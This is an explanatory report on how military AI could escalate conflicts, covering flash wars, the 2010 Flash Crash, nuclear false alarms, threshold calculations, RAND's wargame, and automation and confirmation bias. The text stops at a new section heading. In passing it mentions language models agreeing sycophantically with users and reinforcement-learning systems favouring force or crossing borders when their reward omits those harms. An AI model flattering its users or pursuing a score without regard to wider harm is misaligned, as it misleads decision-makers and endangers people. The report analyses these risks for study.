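# How Speed, Confirmation Bias and Learned Objectives in Military AI Could Escalate Conflicts

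## What is escalation, and where does AI enter military decisions?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as picking out vehicles in drone video, summarising intelligence or steering a weapon. The United States was already using an AI program to plan troop and supply movements in the 1990s. Since about 2017, armed forces have brought AI much closer to decisions about the use of force, and strategists have begun to ask whether it could make a conflict wider or more violent than anyone intended.

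Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Intensity rises when a state uses a new kind of weapon or attacks a new class of target. Scope grows when the fighting spreads to new territory or draws in new states. Under this definition, an act can be escalation even if the side taking it does not see it that way. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an attack on an air-defence site simply because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders had not faced cruise missiles in that war before, and saw their use as a major escalation.

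### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A government escalates deliberately when it knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain. Germany did this in the First World War when it let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction, hoping to strangle the British economy. The campaign helped bring the United States into the war.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other side. In 1950, for example, United Nations forces drove into North Korea after expelling its army from the South. Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, and Beijing's warnings were too subtle to change that view. Chinese troops entered the war, which continued for more than two years.

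Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised attack, but that act can provoke deliberate responses. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Distinguishing these kinds of escalation matters in practice because they need different remedies. A threat may deter a government that is considering a deliberate step, but it doesn't help when the government hasn't noticed a danger and needs someone to point it out. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment and clear orders. One remedy can also undermine another, since forces on high alert to deter an attack have more opportunities for accidents. AI could play a part in any of these cases. A program that mistakes a bus for a missile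 launcher may cause accidental escalation. Even correctly identifying a launcher may lead to inadvertent escalation if the program helps a commander destroy it without anyone asking how the enemy will interpret the strike.

Wars that break out without policymakers' authorisation are rare, the MIT Center for International Studies points out. That is a reason for less alarm about escalation, but it doesn't rule out wars that one side authorises and the other fails to foresee. Mao Zedong's government authorised China's entry into the Korean War, for example, and the Americans did not expect it.

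### Ladders, first strikes and spirals

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of actions, from protest to all-out nuclear war, that analysts can use to measure how far a crisis has gone. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out a 44-rung version in *On Escalation* (1965). It begins with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends with "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal (The Harvard Crimson, 1965). The rungs between include a confrontation of wills at rung 4, large conventional war at rung 12 and "barely nuclear war" at rung 15 (Prospect).

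Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups, and crossing a threshold matters more than moving within a group. For example, Daniel Post of the US Naval War College told Prospect that more Russian air sorties in Ukraine would not really be escalation, but Russian strikes on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would take the war to a new level.

Kahn did not think states had to keep climbing. In a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, he wrote that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". The historian Lawrence Freedman still finds the ladder "too neat", partly because people climb ladders on purpose, while much escalation happens by mistake. The economist Thomas Schelling preferred to picture a slope that steepens towards a chasm, with the two adversaries roped together and neither sure where they will slip.

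James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that adversaries have no shared understanding of where AI-enhanced weapons belong on an escalation ladder drawn up in the Cold War. If one navy sees a swarm of drones as a cheap patrol and its opponent sees it as the start of an attack, they could repeat the Bosnian misunderstanding.

People can lose control of a conflict without AI. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people, or more recently AI systems, make each side's decisions. *Dancing with the Bear* (Morgan, 2012) recounts that from the late 1990s a growing number of the Pentagon's wargames ended in uncontrolled escalation, even though the scenarios called for only limited American intervention against much weaker opponents. Analysts at first blamed overly aggressive players on the enemy team or the futuristic weapons in some scenarios,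 but the escalation recurred across too many different scenarios and participants for those explanations to hold up. Any finding that an AI system escalates in a wargame therefore needs to be compared with how people have behaved in wargames.

Part of the danger comes from the advantage of striking first. Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when both fear war. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) credits Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the first full account of the theory. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government puts its loss at 100 if the enemy strikes first, 60 if it strikes first itself, and 0 if nobody strikes. Its expected loss from waiting is 100 times the probability of an enemy attack, so it does better to wait as long as it thinks that probability is below 60%. If striking first did not reduce its loss,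 fear of an attack would give it no reason to strike. Now suppose both sides have sensors and missiles that can destroy most of the other's forces before they move, so that the loss from striking first falls to 30. Each government then does better to strike once it thinks the probability of an enemy attack is above 30%. Each also knows that the other has made the same calculation, which is a reason to think an attack more likely than before. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether this reasoning could trap two rational players, with each one's fear multiplying the other's.

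The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, because no authority stands above states to keep the peace, even states satisfied with the status quo struggle to reach goals they share. The steps one state takes to protect itself often make its neighbours less safe. In Jervis's spiral model, each side reads the other's defensive steps as hostile and responds with its own, which the first side then takes as proof that it was right to worry. For example, a state might move air-defence missiles to its border after a neighbour's exercise. The missiles can reach the neighbour's airfields, so the neighbour disperses its bombers, and the first state's analysts report that the bombers are preparing for war. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself in this way.

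Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which war comes because an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the two models, often either threats or concessions will work, while the other will make things worse. A planner who assumes the wrong model, or a planning program built on it, will recommend the harmful option. Johnson expects AI to speed up spirals and leave less time to de-escalate. This argument is theoretical, and the report covers the evidence for and against it later.

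### From sensor to action

Military decisions about force tend to pass through the same stages: detect, interpret, recommend, authorise and act. For example, two states might be in dispute over a strait when a surveillance drone films a line of trucks near the coast at dusk.

An image-recognition program marks one truck as a probable missile launcher. The Pentagon started Project Maven with Google in 2017 to do this kind of work, using neural networks to recognise and classify targets in more battlefield data than any staff could watch. Somebody then has to decide whether the launcher is there to defend the coast, take part in an exercise, or fire on ships. Software combines the picture with satellite images and intercepted radio traffic, and a language model drafts a paragraph for the duty officer. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a study group at Harvard's Belfer Center,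 reports that Ukraine has used software from the American company Palantir to merge commercial satellite imagery with classified intelligence, and that the combined picture guided long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson.

A planning program might then list options, such as continued surveillance, a warning over a hotline, jamming or a missile strike, and estimate how long each would take and how likely it is to succeed. This program is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to help find targets, are also decision-support systems. In the example, a commander reads the list and authorises a strike, and a crew fires the missile.

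An error near the start can reach the commander uncorrected. The program that marked the truck as a launcher may have attached a probability of 80%. If the drafted paragraph leaves out that probability, the commander sees a list of ways to deal with a launcher, without the warning that there is a 20% chance the truck isn't one.

An autonomous weapon shortens the sequence because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The commander therefore authorises the attack before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will hit. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* stresses that this definition depends on what the human does, regardless of the technology in the machine. A drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target is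 therefore not an autonomous weapon. Military writers say that a person is "in the loop" when they must approve each attack, "on the loop" when they supervise and can step in, and "out of the loop" when they do neither.

Two kinds of AI come up often in arguments about escalation. One is the language model, a neural network (a very large adjustable mathematical function) that learns to predict the next word across enormous quantities of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. When it has software tools and a goal, it can work through many steps alone, and developers call it an agent. A language model can be fluent but wrong, and it tends to agree with its user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

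Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function is the rule that scores what the system does in training. The designer of a simulated air battle might award one point for each enemy aircraft shot down and deduct one for each aircraft lost. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring actions more likely. If flying across a neutral border costs no points, nothing in the training discourages it. Designers also choose a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward or loss counts compared with an immediate one. At 0.9 per step, a loss of 100 points ten steps away counts as a loss of about 35 now. Developers also use reinforcement learning to shape language models, so the two kinds of system overlap.

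### How far adoption had gone by December 2026

The United States has published the most about its plans for military AI. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy, widely known as the AI Acceleration Strategy, set up seven projects. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations. GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

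Project Grant has had less attention, but it may matter as much for escalation as any of the others. It aims to turn deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". An adversary may not interpret that pressure as its planners intended, which is the problem Jervis described.

The strategy's "Speed Wins" section tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The strategy calls for commanders to have the newest models within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among possible "blockers", and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

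A memorandum shows intent, but public evidence of actual use is patchier. American media reported that the US military used Anthropic's language model, Claude, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in preparing an attack on Iran's supreme leader. Desmarais, in *AI on the battlefield*, asked outside experts what that probably involved. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought it was fairly mundane work such as analysing satellite images, with people interpreting the results. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, described the armed forces as still in a "trial phase". The Pentagon has since dropped Anthropic, which would not lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and signed a contract with OpenAI.

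The US military has been setting up separate organisations for drones. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* brought scattered programmes under one manager. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he presented as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026), at the same level as the headquarters that run American operations in Europe or the Pacific. Each service will add its own component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

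The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability. A new combatant command needs legislation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission statement, which refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", since many unmanned aircraft have a human pilot on the ground.

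Outsiders know less about China. Its government published a national AI plan in 2017 and in 2020 affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technologies, as part of modernising its armed forces by 2035. The Belfer Center also describes researchers at Xi'an Technological University using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Yet Verdi and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Desmarais that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military in any way. That is too strong as a description of Chinese policy and research, but it may be more accurate for weapons in service, since a university simulation is very different from a fielded targeting system.

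Russia is even harder to judge. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The war in Ukraine is the most visible case of fighting with AI and autonomous weapons, but the Belfer Center's detailed example from that war is Ukrainian. Verdi rated Russia's AI as less sophisticated than China's. The public record is therefore mostly about the United States and its partners, even though an escalation spiral also depends on what the other side does.

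These systems could cause escalation in three ways, though specialists dispute how strong each effect is. First, machines may shorten the time between a warning and a response until nobody can check the warning. In the extreme case, this could produce a flash war, in which automated systems react to one another and escalate the fighting before people can intervene. Second, people who expect an attack may look for and interpret evidence to fit that belief (confirmation bias), then accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), so that a false threat looks real. Third, a system trained to maximise a score may come to favour force if the score leaves out the harm of a larger war.

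## How can faster decisions push a crisis towards war?

The evidence differs for the two dangers of speed, a flash war and a warning that nobody has time to check. No flash war is known to have happened, so the case for one rests on theory, a comparison with stock markets and a little wargaming. Hurried decisions about warnings have a longer history, since false warnings of nuclear attack reached American and Soviet officers several times during the Cold War, long before weapons used modern AI.

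### Machines that respond to each other

Much of the thinking about flash war comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. His book *Army of None* (2018) has a part called "Flash War". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre noted that warships have carried air defences with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. Once the crew switch it on, the system detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, because several may arrive from different directions faster than people can react. Scharre expects this kind of fighting to spread over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side respond to one another along a whole front. Commanders, like coaches on a touchline, would be able to change the general plan but not to step in.

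Militaries feel pressure to let machines make decisions because a rival might do so, though few officers want this. Scharre (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, quotes Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, who wondered in May 2016 how the United States would respond to a competitor whose machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Two months earlier, Work had said that his country would delegate lethal authority only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare. He admitted that a less cautious competitor might force the United States to reconsider.

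Physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how a fight might begin between two swarms of armed drones deployed close together during a severe political crisis. Each swarm's software has to deal with any sign of attack within a fraction of a second, since any delay may mean losing the drones before they can be used. But the sign may be false. Sunlight glinting off metal could look like a rocket flame, an enemy drone could swerve unexpectedly, or a sensor could fail. If the software responds by firing, the other swarm comes under real attack, and from then on both sides' machines are reacting to real attacks.

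Engineers could not rehearse this encounter, because no country will give an adversary its control software. They can only test their own swarm against a guess at the enemy's. Sauer had already written in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that the events arising from two such swarms "could never be trained, tested, nor truly foreseen". Both men campaign for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and their article ends by calling for one. However, they say the loop can occur only when both sides use autonomous weapons.

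### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Almost everyone who writes about flash war compares it to the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, on 30 September 2010.

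The collapse began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a big investor started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling speed by the volume of trading, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts.

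In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their net holdings by only about 200. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. The price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange. An automatic rule then stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to climb.

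Shares followed the futures down. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points at its worst, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the value briefly lost at $1 trillion. While the E-Mini recovered, hundreds of shares and funds were still falling, some to a penny or less.

Sources disagree about how far high-frequency trading caused the crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an American battalion commander and two academics, calls high-frequency algorithms its primary drivers. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) gives a more careful account, based on regulators' trading data. Gregg Berman, an SEC official, found no support for the view that high-frequency trading firms had directly caused a wave of selling. Seventeen of these firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the value of shares traded that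 day, about the same share as on the days before and after. They turned from neutral to net sellers roughly in step with the rest of the market, and "did ride that wave down". The fall began when a person decided to sell a large amount through a badly designed program, and high-frequency trading made it steeper.

People made the second half of the crash worse. Trading firms told the SEC that they had withdrawn because prices were moving too fast to believe. Staff could not tell whether their data feed had broken or the market really was collapsing, and either was a reason to stop trading. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point, and Berman was astonished that buyers across the whole market could not come up with $25 million for them. A minute later the shares were down 36%, and over the next five minutes they rose by more than 25%. An officer looking at a screen full of missiles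 has the same doubt about whether to believe it, but cannot withdraw as the trading firms did.

### When speed makes an exchange grow

A simple model shows how faster responses can worsen escalation. Suppose each side answers an action with one *r* times as strong. After *n* responses, the exchange is *r*ⁿ times as intense as at the start. If people need 60 seconds to notice and intervene, *n* reaches 60 divided by the number of seconds between responses. The figures below are invented, and give the intensity when people intervene, taking the first action as 1.

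| Response factor *r* | A response every 20 seconds (3 in all) | A response every 2 seconds (30 in all) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.33 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 1.73 | 237 |

With a response factor of 1.1, a slow exchange grows by a third in a minute, while a fast one grows seventeenfold. People would have to step in after 6 seconds to limit the fast exchange to the same growth as the slow one. With a factor of 0.9, the fast exchange dies away almost completely within the minute, so speed makes it safer. Because speed amplifies an existing tendency, anyone who argues that a flash war could happen has to explain why machines would answer each blow with a harder one.

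Automated systems might retaliate with more force than they received because they were programmed to. For example, a navy that wants to deter attacks on its ships could program its drones to hit back harder than they were hit. Retaliation can also escalate when both sides mean to respond in proportion. If each side's sensors overestimate the damage it has suffered by 10%, each response will be 1.1 times as strong as the attack before it.

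Altmann and Sauer mention a real case of this kind from bookselling. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the rival's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%. There was only about one round a day, so the rise took weeks, but nobody checked the prices. The extent of the escalation depends on how many times the programs respond before a person notices, so a slow exchange that nobody watches can escalate as far as a fast one.

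Faster responses also make a test harder to trust. Suppose engineers cannot tell whether the factor will be 0.98 or 1.02. With one response every 20 seconds, the result after a minute is 0.94 or 1.06 times the starting level, so the uncertainty hardly matters. With one every 2 seconds, it is 0.55 or 1.81 times the starting level. Engineers could easily mistake one factor for the other, since it depends partly on the enemy's secret software.

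A real exchange would not keep growing by the same factor, because drones and missiles run out. If the first action is a single shot and each response is 1.1 times the size of the last, 30 responses would take about 180 shots between the two sides. Two swarms of 50 single-shot drones each would run out after about 50 seconds. The fighting could grow beyond that only if it drew in other forces that somebody had already authorised to join automatically.

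### How far the comparison with markets holds

Most fighting takes time and resources, whereas trading is almost instant and nearly free. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres, which leaves time for several telephone calls. Attacks use up weapons and expose the attacking forces. Political leaders can also order a pause, and they have good reason to do so when the dispute is over a few drones.

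In other respects, markets are safer than military crises. The five-second stop on 6 May worked because the exchange could halt every trader at once. Altmann and Sauer point out that no one has such authority over states, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law considers this the main obstacle to using the market's remedy, the "circuit breaker", in war. A government that stops alone may suffer the next attack. Prices also recovered the same afternoon. If machines sink a frigate by mistake, the loss is permanent, and the sailors' deaths give the next decision-maker a new grievance.

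Cyber conflict resembles the market more than some other kinds of conflict do, because cyber operations need no travel time. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest and most dangerously there. Yet he told Rodriguez that malware did not adapt by itself. The Conficker worm, which spread across the internet in several versions, changed because its human designers changed it. The need for human programmers slows this kind of adaptation, but the delay shrinks as AI takes over more programming.

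Missile defence is fast enough to start a runaway exchange, but it is unlikely to do so as long as it hits only missiles, because the attacker did not expect to get them back. The risk is greater when the system misidentifies its target. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing aircrew. Allies could treat those deaths as accidents, but an adversary might not have done so during a tense period.

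Drone swarms fit the theory best because they are quick, numerous and cheap enough to risk. They were still mostly a forecast when Scharre described them in 2025. Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front, but people steered most of them, and the drones did not work together as a swarm.

A flash war therefore seems most plausible as a short, local burst of violence. It would become a larger war only if governments chose to keep fighting, and they would have to decide quickly, with confused evidence about who fired first.

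### Minutes to check a warning

Nuclear forces have worked under this kind of pressure for decades. Altmann and Sauer give flight times of 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles, depending on whether they come from a submarine nearby or from another continent. Bombers and cruise missiles take up to several hours. Leaders have less than the full flight time to decide. Suppose a warning centre needs four minutes to detect and assess a launch, and an order to fire back needs another four to reach the crews and take effect. A leader then has 22 minutes to decide for a 30-minute flight, and two for a 10-minute flight. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

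On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack, and fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked with the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, but these had picked up nothing. Within minutes, the officers established that the warning came from training data accidentally fed into the live warning system.

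Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, American command posts again received reports of incoming missiles. This time the number of missiles reported kept changing, and screens at different headquarters showed different figures. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors and again found no attack. NORAD's computers regularly sent out test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty chip had begun replacing the zeros with other digits. The fault recurred on 6 June.

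On 26 September 1983, in the Soviet Union's best-known false alarm, its new satellite system, Oko, reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He reasoned that the Americans would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because Petrov did not have the power to launch anything, and his superiors could have looked for confirmation themselves. But they would have had less time to do so, and their own watch officer would have told them that the attack was real.

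None of these systems used machine learning. In each case, people had a few minutes to check the warning against evidence that the fault had not affected. NORAD staff used a separate set of sensors, and Petrov used his view of how a sane enemy would attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that AI could help spot faulty sensors but may lack the understanding of the political and military situation needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat.

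### The fear of being hit first

Waiting for certainty can seem dangerous when the other side might strike first. Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he fears that the other is about to and knows that the other fears the same.

A threshold makes this exact. Let *C* be the cost of a needless war, which a government incurs if it strikes an enemy that was not going to attack. Let *D* be the extra loss it suffers if the enemy does attack and hits first. If the probability of attack is *p*, then striking carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C* from a war that need not have happened. Waiting carries an expected loss of *p* × *D*. Striking first is better only if

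*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

In the earlier example, being hit first meant a loss of 100 and striking first a loss of 60, so *C* is 60, *D* is 40 and the threshold is 60%. With the better weapons, *C* is 30, *D* is 70 and the threshold is 30%. A government whose forces could survive any attack and strike back just as effectively would have a *D* of zero.

In Schelling's argument, each side's fear of attack can raise *p*, the chance that the other attacks. Suppose each government puts the chance of a planned enemy attack at 20%, below the 30% threshold. Each also thinks that an enemy with no such plan has a 15% chance of misreading something and firing out of fear. The total probability of attack is then 20% plus 15% of the remaining 80%, or 32%. This is above the threshold, so both do better to strike, although neither has learned anything about the other's plans. A shorter decision time raises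 the 15%, since a rushed enemy is more likely to fire by mistake, so one side's haste gives the other a reason to hurry.

Haste also removes the chance to wait for better information. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 crises, the enemy attacks in 100. A sensor raises an alarm in 90% of those 100 crises and in 10% of the other 900. That gives 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so the probability of an attack after an alarm is 50%. A government that fires when the probability of an attack exceeds 30% will therefore fire after every alarm.

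Now suppose the government has time to consult a second sensor, equally accurate and independent of the first. The second sensor clears 81 of the 90 false alarms and wrongly confirms 9. It confirms 81 of the 90 true alarms and misses 9. A confirmed alarm is 90% likely to be real, so the government fires. An unconfirmed alarm is only 10% likely to be real, so the government holds back. Having time for the second check cuts the number of needless wars from 90 to 9. The government now absorbs a first strike in 9 of the real attacks, but its average loss per alarm still falls from 30 to 20.

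If the second check takes eight minutes and the leader has only two, the leader cannot wait for it. Firing at once brings an average loss of 30 and ignoring the alarm an average loss of 50, so even a calm government would fire. Panic would add to the danger. With the higher threshold of 60%, the same government would hold its fire at a 50% chance of attack, even without the second sensor. A short window is most dangerous when a government also stands to lose most of its forces by waiting.

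AI could affect nearly every term in this calculation. Drones and sensors, with software to combine their data, might track mobile missile launchers and missile submarines. If a government thinks it could lose these forces in a surprise attack, *D* goes up and the threshold comes down. Horowitz doubts that AI can do this soon. An attacker would have to follow launchers spread across a large country and strike them all before they moved, while the defender was trying to hide them. Underwater vehicles have limited power and communicate badly. But a government that fears the technology may lower its threshold whether or not the technology works.

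The sensor's error rates would also be hard to establish. Since there is almost no record of real nuclear attacks, developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated ones, as Horowitz notes. They could measure how often it raised false alarms on ordinary days, but not how well it would recognise a real attack or how it would behave in a crisis unlike any in its training. A leader who treated its output as a sound 50% would be relying on an untested number.

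Time pressure also affects how leaders reason. Horowitz argues that speed pushes them towards quick, intuitive judgement and away from slower, deliberate reasoning, a distinction he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Deadlines have also changed the behaviour of some language models in simulated crises. AI can shorten the time leaders have to decide, but software that recognised a launch sooner would lengthen it.

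### Deciding in advance

When a leader cannot decide in the time available, a state has to settle part of the decision beforehand. It may adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing before enemy warheads arrive. It may also give commanders authority to fire in specified circumstances, a practice called pre-delegation, or program a machine to act when those circumstances arise. All of these save minutes, but they also fix the response before anyone knows what the crisis is about.

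The Soviet Perimeter system is the best-known example, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. As Horowitz describes it, Perimeter would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody replied, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets that carried the order to strike the United States. This could have relieved the pressure on Soviet leaders to act quickly. If they were confident that retaliation would follow even after their own deaths, they had less to lose by waiting to see whether a warning was true. A system like this therefore lowers *D* in the threshold, but it adds the risk that the machine detects an attack that hasn't happened while the General Staff can't be reached.

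Fast conventional warfare might push states the same way. Horowitz reports the concern that a country could fear losing to AI-enabled forces too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation as a precaution. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, adds that AI is unlikely to have this effect alone, but would make other advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, even more destabilising.

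Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that governments will hand many of these decisions to machines. Leaders generally avoid limiting their own choices because they want to control how a war develops. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they know that algorithms can fail. War plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat", since it has talked of building Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that might wait for years off an enemy's coast. Johnson is more pessimistic. He argues that decision-support tools will be fundamentally destabilising if they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition, even where a person still gives the order.

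Which of them is right may depend on the country. Horowitz concludes that states confident of being able to retaliate after a first strike are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, which follows from the threshold. A state with a few missiles at known sites has a large *D* and much more reason to automate than a state with many submarines at sea, whose small *D* allows it to wait. The matter does not seem urgent for the United States. Scharre and Depp (2026) reported in June, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

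Conventional forces face fewer obstacles to delegation. A captain who switches a ship's defences to automatic is delegating in advance, and so is an army that releases a swarm with orders to return fire. Keeping a person formally in charge may not change much. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law imagines software that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania, and offers several responses. The commander, who formally makes the decision, has only minutes, cannot verify the report or consult the contingency plans, and approves what the system recommends.

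### What happened in RAND's wargame

The American research organisation RAND tested these ideas in a wargame with human players, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues. They wanted to know how deterrence in a conventional crisis changes when machines make some of the decisions. The players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give them.

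The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also gave their machines more autonomy to show the other side that they were serious. A state in a real crisis might likewise delegate to its machines for reasons other than saving time. The tactic resembles Schelling's idea that giving up some control over whether a threat is carried out makes the threat more believable. It works only if the opponent notices the change and understands it. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially those meant to calm things down.

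The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, plausibly because an attack on a crewed ship kills people, and both sides know that a government finds this hard to ignore. But the players did not necessarily see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to an ally, so the loss of deterrence may be smaller than it first appears.

This was one exploratory game, and the study recommended running more scenarios. The escalation shows that experts could build a plausible crisis in which fast machines caused trouble. It doesn't show how often that would happen, or whether the same players would have escalated with slower weapons, as participants in the Pentagon's games of the late 1990s repeatedly did. A comparison group would help answer the second question. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a series of crisis games from early 2023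 that used one. The organisers ran them as a randomised trial, varying how much players with at least ten years' experience in national security knew about a rival power's use of AI. However, these games tested the effect of uncertainty about the rival's AI, and no trial of that kind has yet tested the effect of speed alone.

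## How do confirmation bias and trust in machines make a false threat look real?

Extra time to check a warning helps only if the check is independent of the warning. In the earlier calculation, a second sensor removed nine in ten false alarms because its errors were independent of the first sensor's. People can lose that independence without noticing when they see what they expect to see or trust a machine's output too readily.

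### Two biases

Confirmation bias can lead an intelligence officer who expects an attack to mistake a truck in a blurred photograph for a missile launcher, even when no software is involved. If the officer has no opinion about the photograph but reports a launcher because software marked one, that is automation bias.

Confirmation bias leads officers to favour what they already believe. Automation bias leads them to trust whatever the machine produces, so an officer with only this bias would accept "no launcher" as readily as "launcher". The two are more dangerous together because the officer's expectation affects what goes into the machine, and the machine returns it as an apparently neutral finding. People may then fail to question a hunch that they would have questioned if it hadn't come from a machine.

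### Choosing what to collect

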